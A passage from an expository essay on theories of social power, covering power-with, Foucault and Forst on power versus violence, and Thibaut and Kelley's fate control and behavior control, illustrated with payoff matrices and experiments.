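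Jürgen Habermas objected that Arendt's definition excludes strategic power, the kind Weber described, in which people impose their will on others. Suppose a group of generals who trust and consult one another seize the government. Arendt's definition covers what goes on among the generals but not what they do to everyone else. Her defenders can reply that she describes the second part under other names, such as force and violence. But then the claim that power is legitimate rests on a choice of words. The feminist theorist Amy Allen, who otherwise builds on Arendt, rejects that claim. Zheng (2022) explains in *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* that Allen thinks the members of a group can treat one another as equals and still use the power this gives them to dominate outsiders.

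Arendt also wrote that the power of people acting together "vanishes the moment they disperse", so it is doubtful that she thought of it as an ability people keep when they are not using it. Hill's printers go home on Saturday. If they would all go on strike on Monday, Hill has as much reason to be careful on Sunday as he had on Friday. It seems more natural to say that the printers keep their power over the weekend and lose it only if they would no longer strike together.

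### The charge that power-over is a product of male domination

In *Money, Sex, and Power* (1983), the political theorist Nancy Hartsock asked whether men's domination of women had distorted the theory of domination. She took from Marx the view that the leading ideas of a period grow out of its economic relations. Political scientists, she argued, had modelled power on market exchange, which is how the ruling class sees the economy, while workers see it as production. They had also consistently associated power with masculinity. If dominant groups had written the theory of power, it was unsurprising that they equated power with power over others.

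Hartsock wanted to rebuild the concept of power from women's experience, particularly of bearing and raising children. She found that some earlier women writers, including Arendt, had described power as energy and capacity. The psychiatrist Jean Baker Miller similarly defined power as the capacity to produce a change, and thought that women might want a kind of power that increased the power of others. A mother who teaches her son to read has this kind of power. By Dahl's formula she has power over him, because she gets him to do something he would not otherwise do, just as the teacher had power over Jones when he threatened to fail him. The formula leaves out that the boy can now do more and needs her less.

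The origin of a concept does not show that it is mistaken, and people with little power have their own reasons to think about power-over. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon described the difference between men and women as one of power and powerlessness, and called female power "a contradiction in terms, socially speaking". Her critics accused her of presenting women as helpless victims, but she was looking at power from the position of those subject to it. The philosopher Marilyn Frye wrote that total power is unconditional access to other people, and concluded that women take power when they withhold their labour or emotional support from men. Both writers needed the idea of power-over to explain what was wrong with relations between men and women.

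Hartsock's charge is stronger against people who have no concept of power except power over others. A researcher who looks only for commands and victories will find little power in nurseries and schools, even though people there greatly affect what others become able to do. This is a fair criticism of Weber and Dahl, but it does not apply to Morriss, since his definition covers both the mother's ability to teach her son and Hill's ability to dismiss a printer.

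### Young's objection to power as a stock

Some feminists who saw power as something good did not describe it as a capacity. Susan Moller Okin listed it with work, prestige and self-esteem among the goods that husbands and wives share unequally. Iris Marion Young objected that power is a relation, not a thing people can have more or less of. She thought that treating it as a thing draws attention to pairs of people and away from the institutions behind them. She also thought it encourages us to look for domination where a few people hold most of the power. In a society like the United States, she argued, domination closely shapes people's relations even though power is widely dispersed. Follett had made a similar point when she argued that people have to develop power and that no one can hand it out or take it from someone else.

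Okin can accept much of Young's case against treating power as a stock. Saying that a husband has more power than his wife can simply mean that he can get more of what he wants in the marriage, perhaps because he could live on his salary if it ended. This no more makes power a stock than saying that one runner is faster than another makes speed a stock. To equalise their power, a government would have to change wages, childcare or divorce law, the kind of institutions Young wanted people to examine. Young's further claim, that power exists only in action, is harder to accept, because it implies that Mill had no power over his wife as long as he left his legal rights unused.

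### Allen's three definitions

Allen tries to keep what is useful in each of these approaches. She thinks that feminists need a concept of power for three tasks, and gives a definition for each. In Zheng's account of them:

- *Power-over* is the ability of some people to constrain the choices of others, so that they act in ways they otherwise would not. It helps to explain how some groups dominate others, although Allen does not regard all power-over as domination.
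- *Power-to* is the ability of agents to bring about the outcomes they want in the face of constraints. It helps to explain how people whom others dominate still manage to resist.
- *Power-with* is the ability of people acting in concert to attain their ends. It helps to explain solidarity.

Allen needs the third definition, power-with, because of a dilemma about what unites women. If feminists appeal to experiences that all women supposedly share, they leave out some women, often the most vulnerable. If they give up the category of women altogether, they seem to have no common cause. Power-with avoids this dilemma because people can unite around a shared goal without having the same experiences. Allen calls power-with "solidarity" when it aims to overturn domination.

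She regards the three as aspects of one thing, each presupposing the others. In a strike at Hill's works, the printers have power with one another, and each uses a power to resist Hill's power over them. If the strike succeeds, they also have some power over Hill. Later writers have been less concerned with this unity. In *The new concepts of power?*, Pansardi and Marianna Bindi find that the three expressions have become independent concepts, and that theorists no longer argue about which is the real meaning of "power".

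The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that Allen treats power-over as a derivative form of power-to, which seems to conflict with the view that each aspect presupposes the others. The conflict disappears if "power-to" has two senses. In the wide sense, which is all the reductive view requires, it means any ability to bring about outcomes, and all three of Allen's aspects are cases of it. In the narrow sense, it means what a particular agent can do in the face of constraints, and neither power-over nor power-with is a kind of it.

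### Ways of acting together

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh distinguishes three forms of power-with, and a stoppage at Hill's works could take any of them. In *joint intention*, the printers might agree to strike, each intending that they do it together. In *strategic coordination*, they might have no agreement, but each stays at home because she expects the others to do so and would otherwise go to work. In *non-strategic coordination*, each might be so disgusted by Hill's latest dismissal that she stays at home whatever the others do, and the works closes as a result. Only joint intention requires anything like Arendt's acting in concert.

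Abizadeh also holds that power-with and power-over can each be the basis of the other. The printers' power with one another gives them power over Hill. A ruler's power over his soldiers, whom he can have shot for deserting, gives him an army with which he can take a city. Zheng similarly says that rulers would have no more power than anyone else if they did not control the combined powers of their troops and ministers.

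Zheng uses the example of the abolitionist Frederick Douglass to show how the two can fail together. As an enslaved young man, Douglass fought with Edward Covey, the farmer he was working for. Covey ordered another enslaved man to help subdue Douglass, but the man refused, and Covey never again touched Douglass in anger. Covey's power over Douglass had depended partly on help from people he could command.

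Small groups can also have power-with. Zheng describes a 35-day shutdown of the American government that ended hours after ten air traffic controllers, whose work few others could do, called in sick. Zheng therefore adds a second source of power besides numbers, which is how much others need people's labour and compliance.

### Three assassins

Abizadeh's example of three assassins bears most directly on whose power it is when people act together. The three push their victim's car over a cliff. Any two of them would have been enough, but none could have moved it alone.

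Any two of the three assassins are sufficient to kill the victim, so the sufficient pairs are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Assassin 1 belongs to two of these pairs and is necessary to both, since each would fail without him. Abizadeh counts a person's action as a partial cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that was sufficient for the outcome, provided that nothing else brought the outcome about first. By this test, each assassin partly caused the death. An assassin who was the only person able to reach the victim would be necessary to every sufficient set, and so would be a full cause. Before the killing, each of the three therefore has some power to kill the victim, but only with the others.

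Dahl's measure gives a different result. Suppose that each of the other two will push with probability q, independently. If assassin 1 pushes, the victim dies unless both of the others hold back, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)². If he doesn't push, the victim dies only if both of the others push, which has a probability of q². The difference is

M = 1 − (1 − q)² − q² = 2q(1 − q).

If each partner's chance of pushing (q) is 0.5, assassin 1's power on Dahl's measure (M) is 0.5. If q is 0.9, the victim is almost certain to die when assassin 1 pushes (0.99), but M is only 0.18, because the victim would probably have died anyway (0.81). If the partners are certain to push, M is zero. Once q is above 0.5, M falls as the partners become more reliable. Barry would say that assassin 1 has become luckier. Abizadeh thinks this ignores the power he exercises with his partners, and that someone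 can exercise power without being decisive.

This case partly supports the reductive view. The assassins' power over the victim is clearly an ability to bring about an outcome, and so is every form of power-with in this section. Even Arendt's claim that power is an end in itself need not contradict the view if people can value acting together as one of the outcomes they bring about. But if we listed only each person's separate abilities, we would find that none of the three can kill the victim, although he is about to die. A complete list would have to include the three pairs and the whole group, as formal theories of coalitions do. The reductive argument still works if A can be a group, but we can no longer assume that a power over someone belongs to one agent.

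Writers on empowerment often resist this conclusion. *Power through*, a 2019 article, notes that they still treat "power with" as a property of individuals, who collaborate to increase their own power.

### Whether each member shares the group's power

Abizadeh argues that a voter has more power if others are disposed to vote as she does, even if she has no power over them. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test this on an imaginary electorate that votes repeatedly on white supremacy. The 2,000,001 white voters always vote for it and the 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. The white voters decide every result as a group, but no single voter does, so Ingham and Kolodny ask how much partial credit each could earn.

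A white voter who votes yes is one of 2,000,001 people on the winning side. If a black voter voted yes, she would be one of 2,000,002. Either would be on the losing side if they voted no. Their individual scores are almost identical, although the two groups are very unequal in power. The scores differ greatly only if we suppose that, had one white voter opposed white supremacy, the other white voters would have too, because the same social causes shape all their views.

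Ingham and Kolodny reject this way of reasoning because it changes the past that led to the voter's choice as well as the choice itself. In their example, Jones prays for rain only on mornings when he has read that rain is likely. If he had prayed on a dry day, he would have read a forecast of rain, and so it would probably have rained, but this does not give him power over the weather.

Their other example is closer to Hill's works. A boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody does. If one worker had voted for it, perhaps it would have been because the boss had never made the threat, and then the others would have voted for it too. But it would be "a cruel joke", they write, for the boss to tell each worker that she has the power to win the vote with the others. They do not deny that the workers have this power as a group.

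Abizadeh can keep his account of the assassins, who really are pushing. The union case challenges the step from what a group can do to what each member can do with it. Despite the boss's threat, the workers can still win the vote together, but each knows that if she alone votes yes, she will lose her job and the union will lose. To describe the boss's power over them, we need to know what they could do together and how he can prevent it.

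## Physical force and the shaping of other people's options

The boss who threatens to fire union supporters leaves his workers able to vote for the union, but at the risk of losing their jobs. Suppose he instead had guards tie them up until the polls closed. The union would lose either way, but the tied workers could not vote at all. Some theorists think that tying people up is not a way of having power over them, because only someone who can still choose can be subject to power. Others think it is one of the plainest cases of power over a person. The answer affects which outcomes a defender of the reductive view has to discuss.

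### Foucault on power and violence

The best-known argument for the first view comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1982), in *Subject and Power*. He uses "capacity" for our power to change, use or destroy things, with our bodies or with tools, whereas power over people consists of actions that affect other actions. He thinks the two usually occur together, along with communication. A school, for example, works through its buildings, lessons and punishments at once. But he warns against confusing them.

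For Foucault, violence acts on a body or on things, and "closes the door on all possibilities". Someone who exercises power acts instead on what others do or might do, so those others must still be able to act and to respond in several ways. Foucault concludes that "slavery is not a power relationship when man is in chains". On this view, a master has power over a slave who could run away or work slowly, and he uses it by making these things dangerous. Once he has chained the slave, he is only constraining a body. Foucault doesn't regard power and freedom as opposites, because he thinks that if people could not refuse, power would be no different from physical causation.

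Foucault describes exercising power as structuring "the possible field of action of others". He calls this government, in the sixteenth-century sense that covered directing children, souls and the sick as well as states. A person can govern others by tempting them, by making an act easier or harder, or in the extreme by forbidding it absolutely. Violence can also be a means of governing, since a ruler may govern some people by killing others.

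It is hard to say exactly when a person stops having a field of action. A slave in chains can still refuse to eat or to name his accomplices. Either chains do not end power, because one remaining choice is enough for it, or we need to know how many choices a person must keep. It helps to consider each choice separately. The master physically determines whether the slave leaves, but he can still have power over whether the slave talks. Foucault does not say this, but it fits his remark about forbidding absolutely, because a ruler can make one act impossible and leave many others open.

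Foucault also holds that power exists only when someone exercises it. Young agrees, but Mill's case counts against this claim. We can drop the claim and keep his contrast between power and violence by asking whether A is *able* to act on B's choices or only on B's body.

The 1982 essay is in more serious tension with Foucault's other work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two strands in that work, one in which certain people exercise power over others and one in which power is a web of relations that forms the people within it. *Bodies and power, revisited* discusses his earlier idea of a "political technology of the body", which makes bodies both obedient and useful and belongs to nobody in particular. So in the earlier work power operates on bodies, while in the 1982 essay acting on bodies is the mark of violence. The essay also describes a power that "makes individuals subjects".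 If power makes people into subjects, it is hard to see how it can also require subjects who are already free.

The two strands can be partly reconciled if they describe different moments. Drill teaches a recruit to march and to think of himself as a soldier, and later an officer gives him orders that he could refuse. Drill acts on his body, but unlike breaking his leg, it adds to what he can do. Small children are harder to fit in, because the adults raising them are shaping people who cannot yet choose in the sense the 1982 essay requires. And if nobody directs the shaping, it is not an exercise of anyone's ability, so the reductive view has the same trouble with it as with Hayward's housing market.

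### Forst's account of power through reasons

The philosopher Rainer Forst also restricts power to free agents, and he explains more exactly how it affects them. *Noumenal Power* (Forst 2015) defines power as "the capacity of A to motivate B to think or do something" which B would not have thought or done without A. "Noumenal" here means "in thought". The result must also match A's intentions; otherwise Forst calls it influence. This definition is close to Dahl's, except that Forst requires A to *motivate* B, where Dahl wrote that A can "get" B to act.

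Besch, in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?*, breaks the definition down into conditions. If Ada threatens to burn Ben's letters should he leave the yard, she exercises power over him when:

1. she gives him a reason to stay, namely that leaving will cost him the letters;
2. he accepts this as a good enough reason to stay;
3. he is aware of it as his reason, so that it is more than an observer's explanation of what he does;
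4. the reason moves him, and he stays;
5. his staying is what she intended.

The reason that moves B does not have to be a good one. Bajaj and Rossi (2018), in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification*, object to Forst's use of "justification" for whatever moves B, because a man who obeys out of fear of the secret police has a reason to obey but no justification. Forst (2018), in *Noumenal power revisited*, a reply to several other critics, explains that he uses the word descriptively, for anything that a person in fact treats as sufficient. Amy Allen worried instead that the account comes close to the cliché that nobody can oppress you without your permission. Gilabert, who quotes her, thinks we can ask why oppressed people comply without blaming them for it.

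If Ada carries Ben out of the yard, she does not meet the first condition. Forst's example is a handcuffed person being carried away, who does nothing and is for that moment an object like a stone or a tree. Forst adds that force is rarely so isolated, because people who use it mostly want to frighten the victim or onlookers.

He concludes that killing someone can show that power has broken down. A kidnapper has power over his prisoner, and over the family he wants a ransom from, as long as they take his threats seriously. If they stop, he can still shoot the prisoner, but he has lost his power over them. Forst makes the same point about a crowd facing a tank. Once the people stop fearing the tank, it can still crush them, but it no longer has power over them.

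Forst still accepts the reductive view's inclusion claim, at least for what he calls power, because he describes power as a "power to", a capacity to be socially effective, which people then exercise as power over others. He disputes which abilities count as power.

### Gilabert's objections and Forst's answers

Gilabert thinks that Forst describes only part of power. One of his arguments is about threats. Your threat to imprison me can stop me from protesting only if I am convinced that you can imprison me. So if the threat gives you power, he argues, your ability to imprison me must already be power.

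Forst accepts that a kidnapper may have to use violence to make his threats credible, but he points out that "credible" comes from the Latin word for believing. Belief is enough for a threat to work. If Ada lost Ben's letters last week and he has not heard, her threat to burn them will still stop him from leaving. Even if she has the letters, the threat shows only that she can burn paper, which nobody would call power over Ben. Gilabert's argument is better when the threat is to Ben's body. If Ben walks out because he believes that Ada could drag him out, he believes she is able to do something to *him*, and it would be strange to deny that this ability is power over him.

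Gilabert's other main argument is that dictators acquire weapons partly to deter people and partly to get rid of them. When a dictator shoots one protester to frighten another, he influences the second through fear but affects the first by physical power alone. Forst answers that a dictator who destroys people has often lost power over them, or fears losing it. Forst calls the dictator's physical power "powerless" in the sense that he can still kill many of his subjects but cannot make them do what he wants.

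That fits a dictator who fires on a crowd that no longer obeys him and then flees the country. It does not fit a dictator who has a popular rival killed in secret before the rival has refused him anything. This dictator never tried to give the rival a reason, so no attempt has failed, and his hold on the country may be firmer afterwards. Forst could say that he has power over everyone else, who can no longer follow the rival, but that leaves out what he was able to do to the rival.

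Imprisonment is less of a problem for Forst's definition of power over others than it first appears. Bajaj and Rossi say that, on his view, a state that jails people for breaking the law is not exercising power over them. In his reply to critics, however, Forst excludes only the isolated act of destroying or incapacitating someone. A prisoner who gets up at the bell and avoids fights to earn parole is acting on reasons his jailers have given him. By Forst's definition they have power over him for most of his sentence, though perhaps not while officers are physically dragging him.

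Gilabert also asks why anyone should accept the narrower definition, since people ordinarily say that someone who can kill or imprison others has power. Forst answers that he wants to understand a relation in which one person tries to direct another who could always refuse. He says that Arendt, Lukes and the social theorist Mark Haugaard also take power to be a relation between free agents. He does not mind if people speak of "sheer physical power", and notes that German has separate words for it, but he thinks a definition that also covers felling a tree is too broad. Besch complains that it is unclear whether Forst means to define all power or only power over others, and notes that the power to chew ice cream would refute a definition of all power. In his reply to Gilabert, Forst makes clear that he means social power. This makes his view more plausible, but it also brings him closer to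 Gilabert, since both now recognise a physical ability and an ability to move people through reasons.

Besch also doubts that all power contrasts with force. If riot police have to drag protesters out of a square, the ruler's order to leave has failed. But a gunman who wants a wallet tries to make refusal seem impossible. The better he succeeds, the less his victim feels there is a choice, yet we would not say that his power over the victim shrinks.

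The disagreement is even smaller if we compare abilities. Anyone who can carry Ben out, and can make him believe it, can usually get him to walk out. Ada could carry him out but not get him to walk if he were asleep, or so stubborn that he would rather be dragged. In the stubborn case, Forst must say that Ada has no power over whether Ben leaves, even though she can put him outside whenever she likes. This is hard to accept, because Ben is no more able to stay in the yard than a timid man would be. So it is better to count force as power over a person, as Gilabert does. Forst is still right that Ada can make a timid man walk out but cannot make the stubborn Ben do so.

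### Ben in the yard again

The table shows whether each act open to Ada at the gate is an exercise of power over Ben under each of the three accounts.

| What Ada does | What she changes | Foucault | Forst | Gilabert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries him out | Where his body is | No, this is physical constraint | No | Yes |
| Locks the gate | Which acts are open to him | Yes, if he can still act in other ways | Yes, if he changes his plans because of it | Yes |
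| Threatens to burn his letters if he leaves | What leaving would cost him | Yes | Yes, if he believes her and stays | Yes |
| Persuades him with honest reasons | What he believes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The lock is the hardest case to place. It acts on a thing, which sounds like what Foucault calls violence, but it affects Ben by changing what he can do. On Forst's account, much depends on what Ben knows. If he sees the padlock and settles down with a book, he is acting on a reason that Ada gave him. If he walks up to the gate and finds that it will not open, the lock has stopped him without giving him a reason. It seems odd that the same lock would give Ada power over him in one case and not in the other.

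Foucault leaves it unclear whether persuasion is an exercise of power. He separates communication from power, yet also says that people produce effects of power by changing what others know. Forst is clear that a good teacher exercises power over a student who trusts her, if she wants the student to accept what she says, though he reports that Lukes disagrees. Foucault and Forst both exclude physically carrying someone, but neither clearly separates threatening a person from honestly warning them that the wall is about to fall. Requiring that power act on choices therefore does not pick out what most people mean when they say that one person has power over another.

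### Which outcomes the reduction needs

If force counts, Ada's power over Ben is partly like her power over a sack of potatoes, which depends on her strength and the sack's weight. The inclusion claim is then easy to defend. So is the demarcation claim, because we can define power over people as the ability to bring about outcomes that happen to people. But this definition includes a surgeon's ability to remove an unconscious patient's appendix and almost everyone's ability to trip a passer-by. It also leaves out the fact that Ben, unlike the potatoes, can hide the letters or promise to stay and then leave.

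If only acting on someone's choices counts as having power over them, Ben's position at noon is, as before, not enough to show whether Ada has power over him. The relevant outcomes must include which acts were open to him, what he would have lost by each, and what reasons he acted on. These are all states of affairs that Ada can bring about, so the inclusion claim still holds. A defender of the demarcation claim has to say that these are the outcomes meant, since a list of where people and things end up is not enough. The description "Ben would lose his letters if he left" does not mention who has power over whom, so it is less open to the charge of circularity than "Ben leaves because he is afraid of Ada".

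Some outcomes include a choice by the other person. Ada cannot get an apology or a vote from Ben by moving his body, because Ben must choose to give either one. Forst and Gilabert also have less to dispute about the kidnapper if outcomes are listed one by one, as with the threat that Ben defied. Both can agree that the kidnapper can still kill his prisoner but can no longer make the family pay.

Whether Ada threatens to burn the letters or warns Ben about the wall, he believes that he will lose something if he makes the wrong choice, and he may be right. But Ada decides whether the letters burn, while the wall will fall whatever she wants. To distinguish threats from warnings, an account of outcomes has to include both what Ben loses by choosing each option and what Ada could make him lose by choosing it.

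## Fate control and behavior control in social psychology

Social psychologists use a table to show both what Ben would lose by each of his options and what Ada could make him lose. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed this approach, now called *interdependence theory*, in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) and *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). They borrowed the table, called a payoff matrix, from game theory. Each row is something Ben can do, each column is something Ada can do, and each cell shows how well Ben fares if both happen. A full matrix also has numbers for Ada.

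According to *Power and Social Influence in Relationships* (Simpson, Farrell and colleagues, 2015), Thibaut and Kelley defined power as one partner's ability to directly influence the quality of the other's outcomes. Their "outcomes" are payoffs, meaning what a person gets out of a situation minus the costs, so they are narrower than Morriss's states of affairs.

### What Ben would lose by leaving

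Thibaut and Kelley compared a person's payoffs with two standards. The *comparison level* is what he thinks he is due, judging by his own past and what he sees other people get. He is satisfied if his payoffs are above this level. The *comparison level for alternatives* is the best he could get elsewhere, and he leaves if his payoffs fall below it.

Suppose Ben's life at Ada's house is worth 8 to him, he thinks he deserves 9, and his sister's spare room would be worth 5. He is dissatisfied, but he stays. His dependence on Ada is the difference between 8 and 5, which is 3. If his sister lets the room to someone else and the next best place is a hostel worth 1, his dependence rises to 7, although Ada has done nothing and his life there is unchanged.

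Simpson and colleagues illustrate a related theory with a couple, Mary and Richard. Mary relies on Richard for money, while he could easily find another partner, so he usually gets his way. If Mary inherits money, she may begin to expect more from him. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, the inheritance has improved her alternatives to the relationship.

Richard also depends on Mary, for affection and for running the house. The sociologist Richard Emerson allowed for this in 1962. Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain that he used *joint dependence* for the sum of two people's dependence on each other, which is separate from who depends more. If Ada and Ben would each lose 3 by parting, neither has more power, but they can hurt each other more than two lodgers who would hardly notice parting could. People seem to draw the same distinction in daily life. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues, in *How do people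 think about interdependence?*, found that people reliably tell situations apart on five dimensions, including separate dimensions for mutual dependence and power.

### Letters and a lamp

Thibaut and Kelley also distinguished two ways in which one person can affect another's payoffs. Callahan (1973), in *Conditions Affecting Attempts to Convert Fate Control to Behavior Control*, gives their definitions. *Fate control* is the ability to affect another person's payoffs regardless of what that person does. Suppose that each morning Ada either hands over Ben's letters or keeps them, while Ben either reads or sings. His payoffs are:

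| | a1: Ada hands over the letters | a2: Ada keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| **b1: Ben reads** | 8 | 2 |
| **b2: Ben sings** | 8 | 2 |

Ada can move Ben's outcomes over a range of 6, which is the amount of fate control she has over him. Callahan's example of fate control is an infant, whose parents determine how it fares whatever it does.

*Behavior control* is the ability to make it worthwhile for another person to change what he does by changing what one does oneself. Suppose the house has one lamp, which Ada puts in the yard or in the hall, and Ben wants to read by it:

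| | a1: the lamp is in the yard | a2: the lamp is in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| **b1: Ben sits in the yard** | 8 | 2 |
| **b2: Ben sits in the hall** | 2 | 8 |

If Ben can see the lamp, he goes to it and gets 8. Ada then determines where he sits but not how good his evening is. With the letters, she determines how good his day is but gives him no reason to read instead of singing.

Dahl's measure of power, M, is the difference that A's act makes to the probability of B's act. If moving the lamp always brings Ben into the hall, M is 1. Keeping his letters makes no difference to whether he sings, so M is 0, although most people would mind losing their letters far more than having to change seats.

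### Making Ben's payoffs depend on what he does

Ada can control what Ben does by handing over the letters only on days when he reads. Reading then brings him 8 and singing brings him 2, though she could have rewarded singing instead. The matrix has not changed, but Ada's acts now depend on Ben's. Thibaut and Kelley called this the conversion of fate control into behavior control. In Dowding's terms, Ada has changed Ben's incentive structure.

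To convert fate control into behavior control, Ada has to find out what Ben has done before she decides about the letters, and, as Callahan notes, she has to keep monitoring him. Ben also has to know the rule, but he can learn it from what happens to his letters without being told. If Ada had to post or burn the letters before Ben had spoken, she would still have fate control but could not convert it.

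Ben's alternatives limit what Ada can demand. Suppose she will hand over the letters only if he does a tedious chore. If he could not leave the house, he would do any chore that lowered his outcome by less than 6, since he gets 2 if he refuses. But because his sister's room is worth 5 to him, he will move out rather than do a chore that lowers his outcome by more than 3. The limit on what Ada can get from him is therefore his dependence on her, and it would rise if his sister rented the room to someone else.

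It is less clear that people who have fate control try to convert it into behavior control. Callahan describes two earlier experiments, by Rothbart in 1968 and by Wyer and Polen in 1971, that found no sign that they do. The supervisors in Rothbart's experiment, for example, cared more about dividing the rewards fairly than about improving their workers' performance. Callahan suspected that the participants, who were students earning course credit, did not think small sums of money justified trying to control someone.

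Callahan therefore recruited 40 men and 40 women who came to earn money. Each supervised a worker of the same sex who addressed envelopes over three periods. The worker was the experimenter's confederate, and always began badly but improved for only half of the supervisors. Callahan varied how freely supervisors could divide the $1.50 available and how far their own pay depended on the worker. Men tried to get better work from the worker when they had a lot of fate control and their own pay was at stake, but the effect was modest. The results for women were marginal.

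These experiments are meant to identify a motive, but motives are hard to infer from pay. A supervisor who pays more for better work may want more envelopes or may think that good work deserves more. A real worker would have the same incentive in both cases, since better work would bring more money. People can therefore gain behavior control over someone merely by treating him as they think he deserves.

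### A matrix that mixes the two

Most situations combine both kinds of control. Suppose Ben can put on his coat and walk to the gate (b1) or stay where he is (b2), while Ada can leave the gate open (a1) or lock it (a2). For Ben, a walk outside is worth 10, finding the gate locked is worth 2, and staying put is worth 6 whatever Ada does.

In the 1978 book, Kelley and Thibaut split such a matrix into parts, much as a statistician separates the effects of two treatments. The mean of the four payoffs is 6. Ben's two rows each average 6, so his own act has an average effect of 0. Ada's columns average 8 and 4, so her act adds or subtracts 2, which is the fate control component. The remainder in each cell is the behavior control component, which comes from the combination of their acts.

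| Acts | Mean | Ben's own act | Ada's act | Combination | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1, a1 | 6 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 10 |
| b1, a2 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| b2, a1 | 6 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 6 |
| b2, a2 | 6 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 6 |

The matrix contains as much fate control as behavior control, but these are averages. Under the 1959 definition, fate control works regardless of what Ben does. Ada therefore has none, because nothing she does to the gate affects Ben's payoff if he stays put. The figure of 2 comes from averaging the rows in which she can and can't affect him.

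Ben can guarantee himself 6 by staying put, so the 0 for his own act does not mean that he has no control over his payoff. His own act also has an average effect of 0 when Ada holds his letters, but there he can guarantee himself only 2, which leaves him much more exposed to her. Strategic logics, which formalise what agents can guarantee, would distinguish the two cases.

How much Ada can take from Ben by locking the gate also depends on what he knows. If he can see that it is locked, he stays put and gets 6 instead of 10. If he can't see whether it is locked, he will set out whenever he thinks it is more likely open than locked, and he gets only 2 if it turns out to be locked.

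### Pairs who did not know they were pairs

So far, conversion has required Ada to know what she is doing. In 1956 Joseph Sidowski and his colleagues Wyckoff and Tabory tested whether two people could learn to treat each other well when neither knew that the other existed. Siegel (1976), in *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*, describes the set-up. Pairs of college students sat in separate booths, each with two buttons, a counter and electrodes on one hand. The experimenters told them to score as many points as possible and let each believe that he was the only participant. One of each student's buttons gave a point to the student in the other booth, and the other button gave that student a shock. Each student had complete fate control over the other and no control over his own payoffs.

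Sidowski and his colleagues called this the *minimal social situation*. Half the pairs received shocks at twice the weakest level a person could feel, and the other half received shocks barely above that level. By the end of the session, students in the first group were rewarding each other on about 65 per cent of their presses, while those in the second group had not improved.

Thibaut and Kelley's explanation was that people repeat an act that a reward has followed and change one that a punishment has followed. Suppose both students follow this rule and press at the same time:

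- If both reward, both repeat, and they go on rewarding each other.
- If both punish, both change, and from the second round they reward each other.
- If one rewards and the other punishes, the one who rewarded gets a shock and changes, while the other gets a point and repeats. Both now punish, so from the third round both reward.

The rule fails if they take turns. Suppose Ada rewards Ben and he punishes her. She changes and punishes him, so he changes and rewards her. She then has no reason to change back, and the pair keeps repeating the same cycle. Kelley, Thibaut and two colleagues ran the experiment in 1962 with points in place of shocks. As the rule predicts, uninformed pairs did better pressing at the same time than taking turns. Siegel reports that when pairs pressed at the same time, 11 of 30 in one condition and 12 of 22 in another settled into rewarding each other.

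In 1966 Rabinowitz, Kelley and Rosenblatt studied pairs in which one student had fate control and the other had behavior control. When both students press at the same time, the rule brings such a pair to mutual reward only if they start there. Only 1 of 20 of these pairs succeeded, but so did only 3 of 20 pairs in which both students had fate control. When the students could press whenever they liked, the mixed pairs did better than the others. This makes sense because one student could now change while the other stayed put.

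The early experimenters did not pay students for their points, and many operated the equipment by hand, which could have given the students clues. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) used networked computers and paid players either 5 pence or nothing on each of 200 rounds. None of the players guessed that anyone else was involved. In the ten pairs, rewarding choices increased slowly. A standard test just missed significance (p = 0.09), but an analysis that took account of the order of the rounds found a reliable upward trend. Groups of three, four and six, in which each player rewarded or failed to reward the next in a circle, did not learn to cooperate, although the rule predicts that groups of four will.

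The players seem to have followed the rule loosely at best. After a reward they repeated their choice more than twice as often as they changed it, but after no reward they showed no clear tendency to change. Siegel's own experiment with 19 pairs of young schoolchildren casts more doubt on the rule. Ten pairs learned to reward each other without help, but at first the children followed the rule only about half the time, as they would have by pressing at random, and they did not follow it significantly more often later.

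These students affected each other's rewards, but they did not bring them about in the sense that matters for power-to. Neither student knew that he had a neighbour, let alone which button would shock that neighbour. Thibaut and Kelley define fate control in terms of affecting another's payoffs, so by their definition each student had complete fate control over the other. If that is enough for power over a person, the inclusion claim fails. A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that the students would gain power over each other only when they learned what their buttons did.

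Colman and colleagues give a domestic example of the same ignorance. Alf packs his son raisins or cheese, and Beth packs her daughter popcorn or peanuts. The children always share their food. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter is allergic to cheese, so each parent determines whether the other's child falls ill. But if neither parent knows that the children share, it would be odd to say that they have power over each other's children.

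### Pratto's criticism

Many psychologists now define power as control over another person's outcomes. Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, objects that this directs attention to the stronger party and neglects what weaker people do to improve their position. The definition also suggests domination, although people who care for others control their outcomes too.

Pratto's most difficult case for the idea that power comes from being free to leave is a helper who is committed to staying with an infant, a very sick person or a country after a disaster. The needy party cannot leave, so it seems to have no power. But the helper will not leave either, which seems to make them equals. The helper even puts the needy party's goals first, which in a relation of domination would show that the needy party was more powerful.

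Distinguishing the two kinds of control solves much of the puzzle. A committed mother still has fate control over her baby, just as Mill still had his legal powers after promising not to use them. The baby has some behavior control over her, because its crying makes picking it up the best thing for her to do. Each has a power that the other lacks, and we need not add the two powers up to decide who has more.

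Pratto also asks whether she has more power than Montezuma. He could hire an army, while she can fly and listen to Mozart. A theory that finds power only within relationships can't compare them, because they have no relationship. This is a good objection to taking power-over as basic. It does not affect the reductive view, which can list what each of them is able to do. But the reductive view provides no way to judge whether being able to hire an army is more power than being able to fly.

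Pratto proposes that having power means being in a state where one's goals can be fulfilled, which depends on one's surroundings as well as one's capacities. A skilled stonemason, for example, cannot build a wall without stones. This is close to Morriss's ableness, and it helps the reductive view, because Pratto describes domination as achieving one's goals by curtailing another's ability to achieve theirs. But it is unclear what her definition implies about Ben if Ada gives him his letters every morning. His goals are being met, so he seems empowered, yet he couldn't get the letters if Ada changed her mind.

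### What a person does and what happens to him

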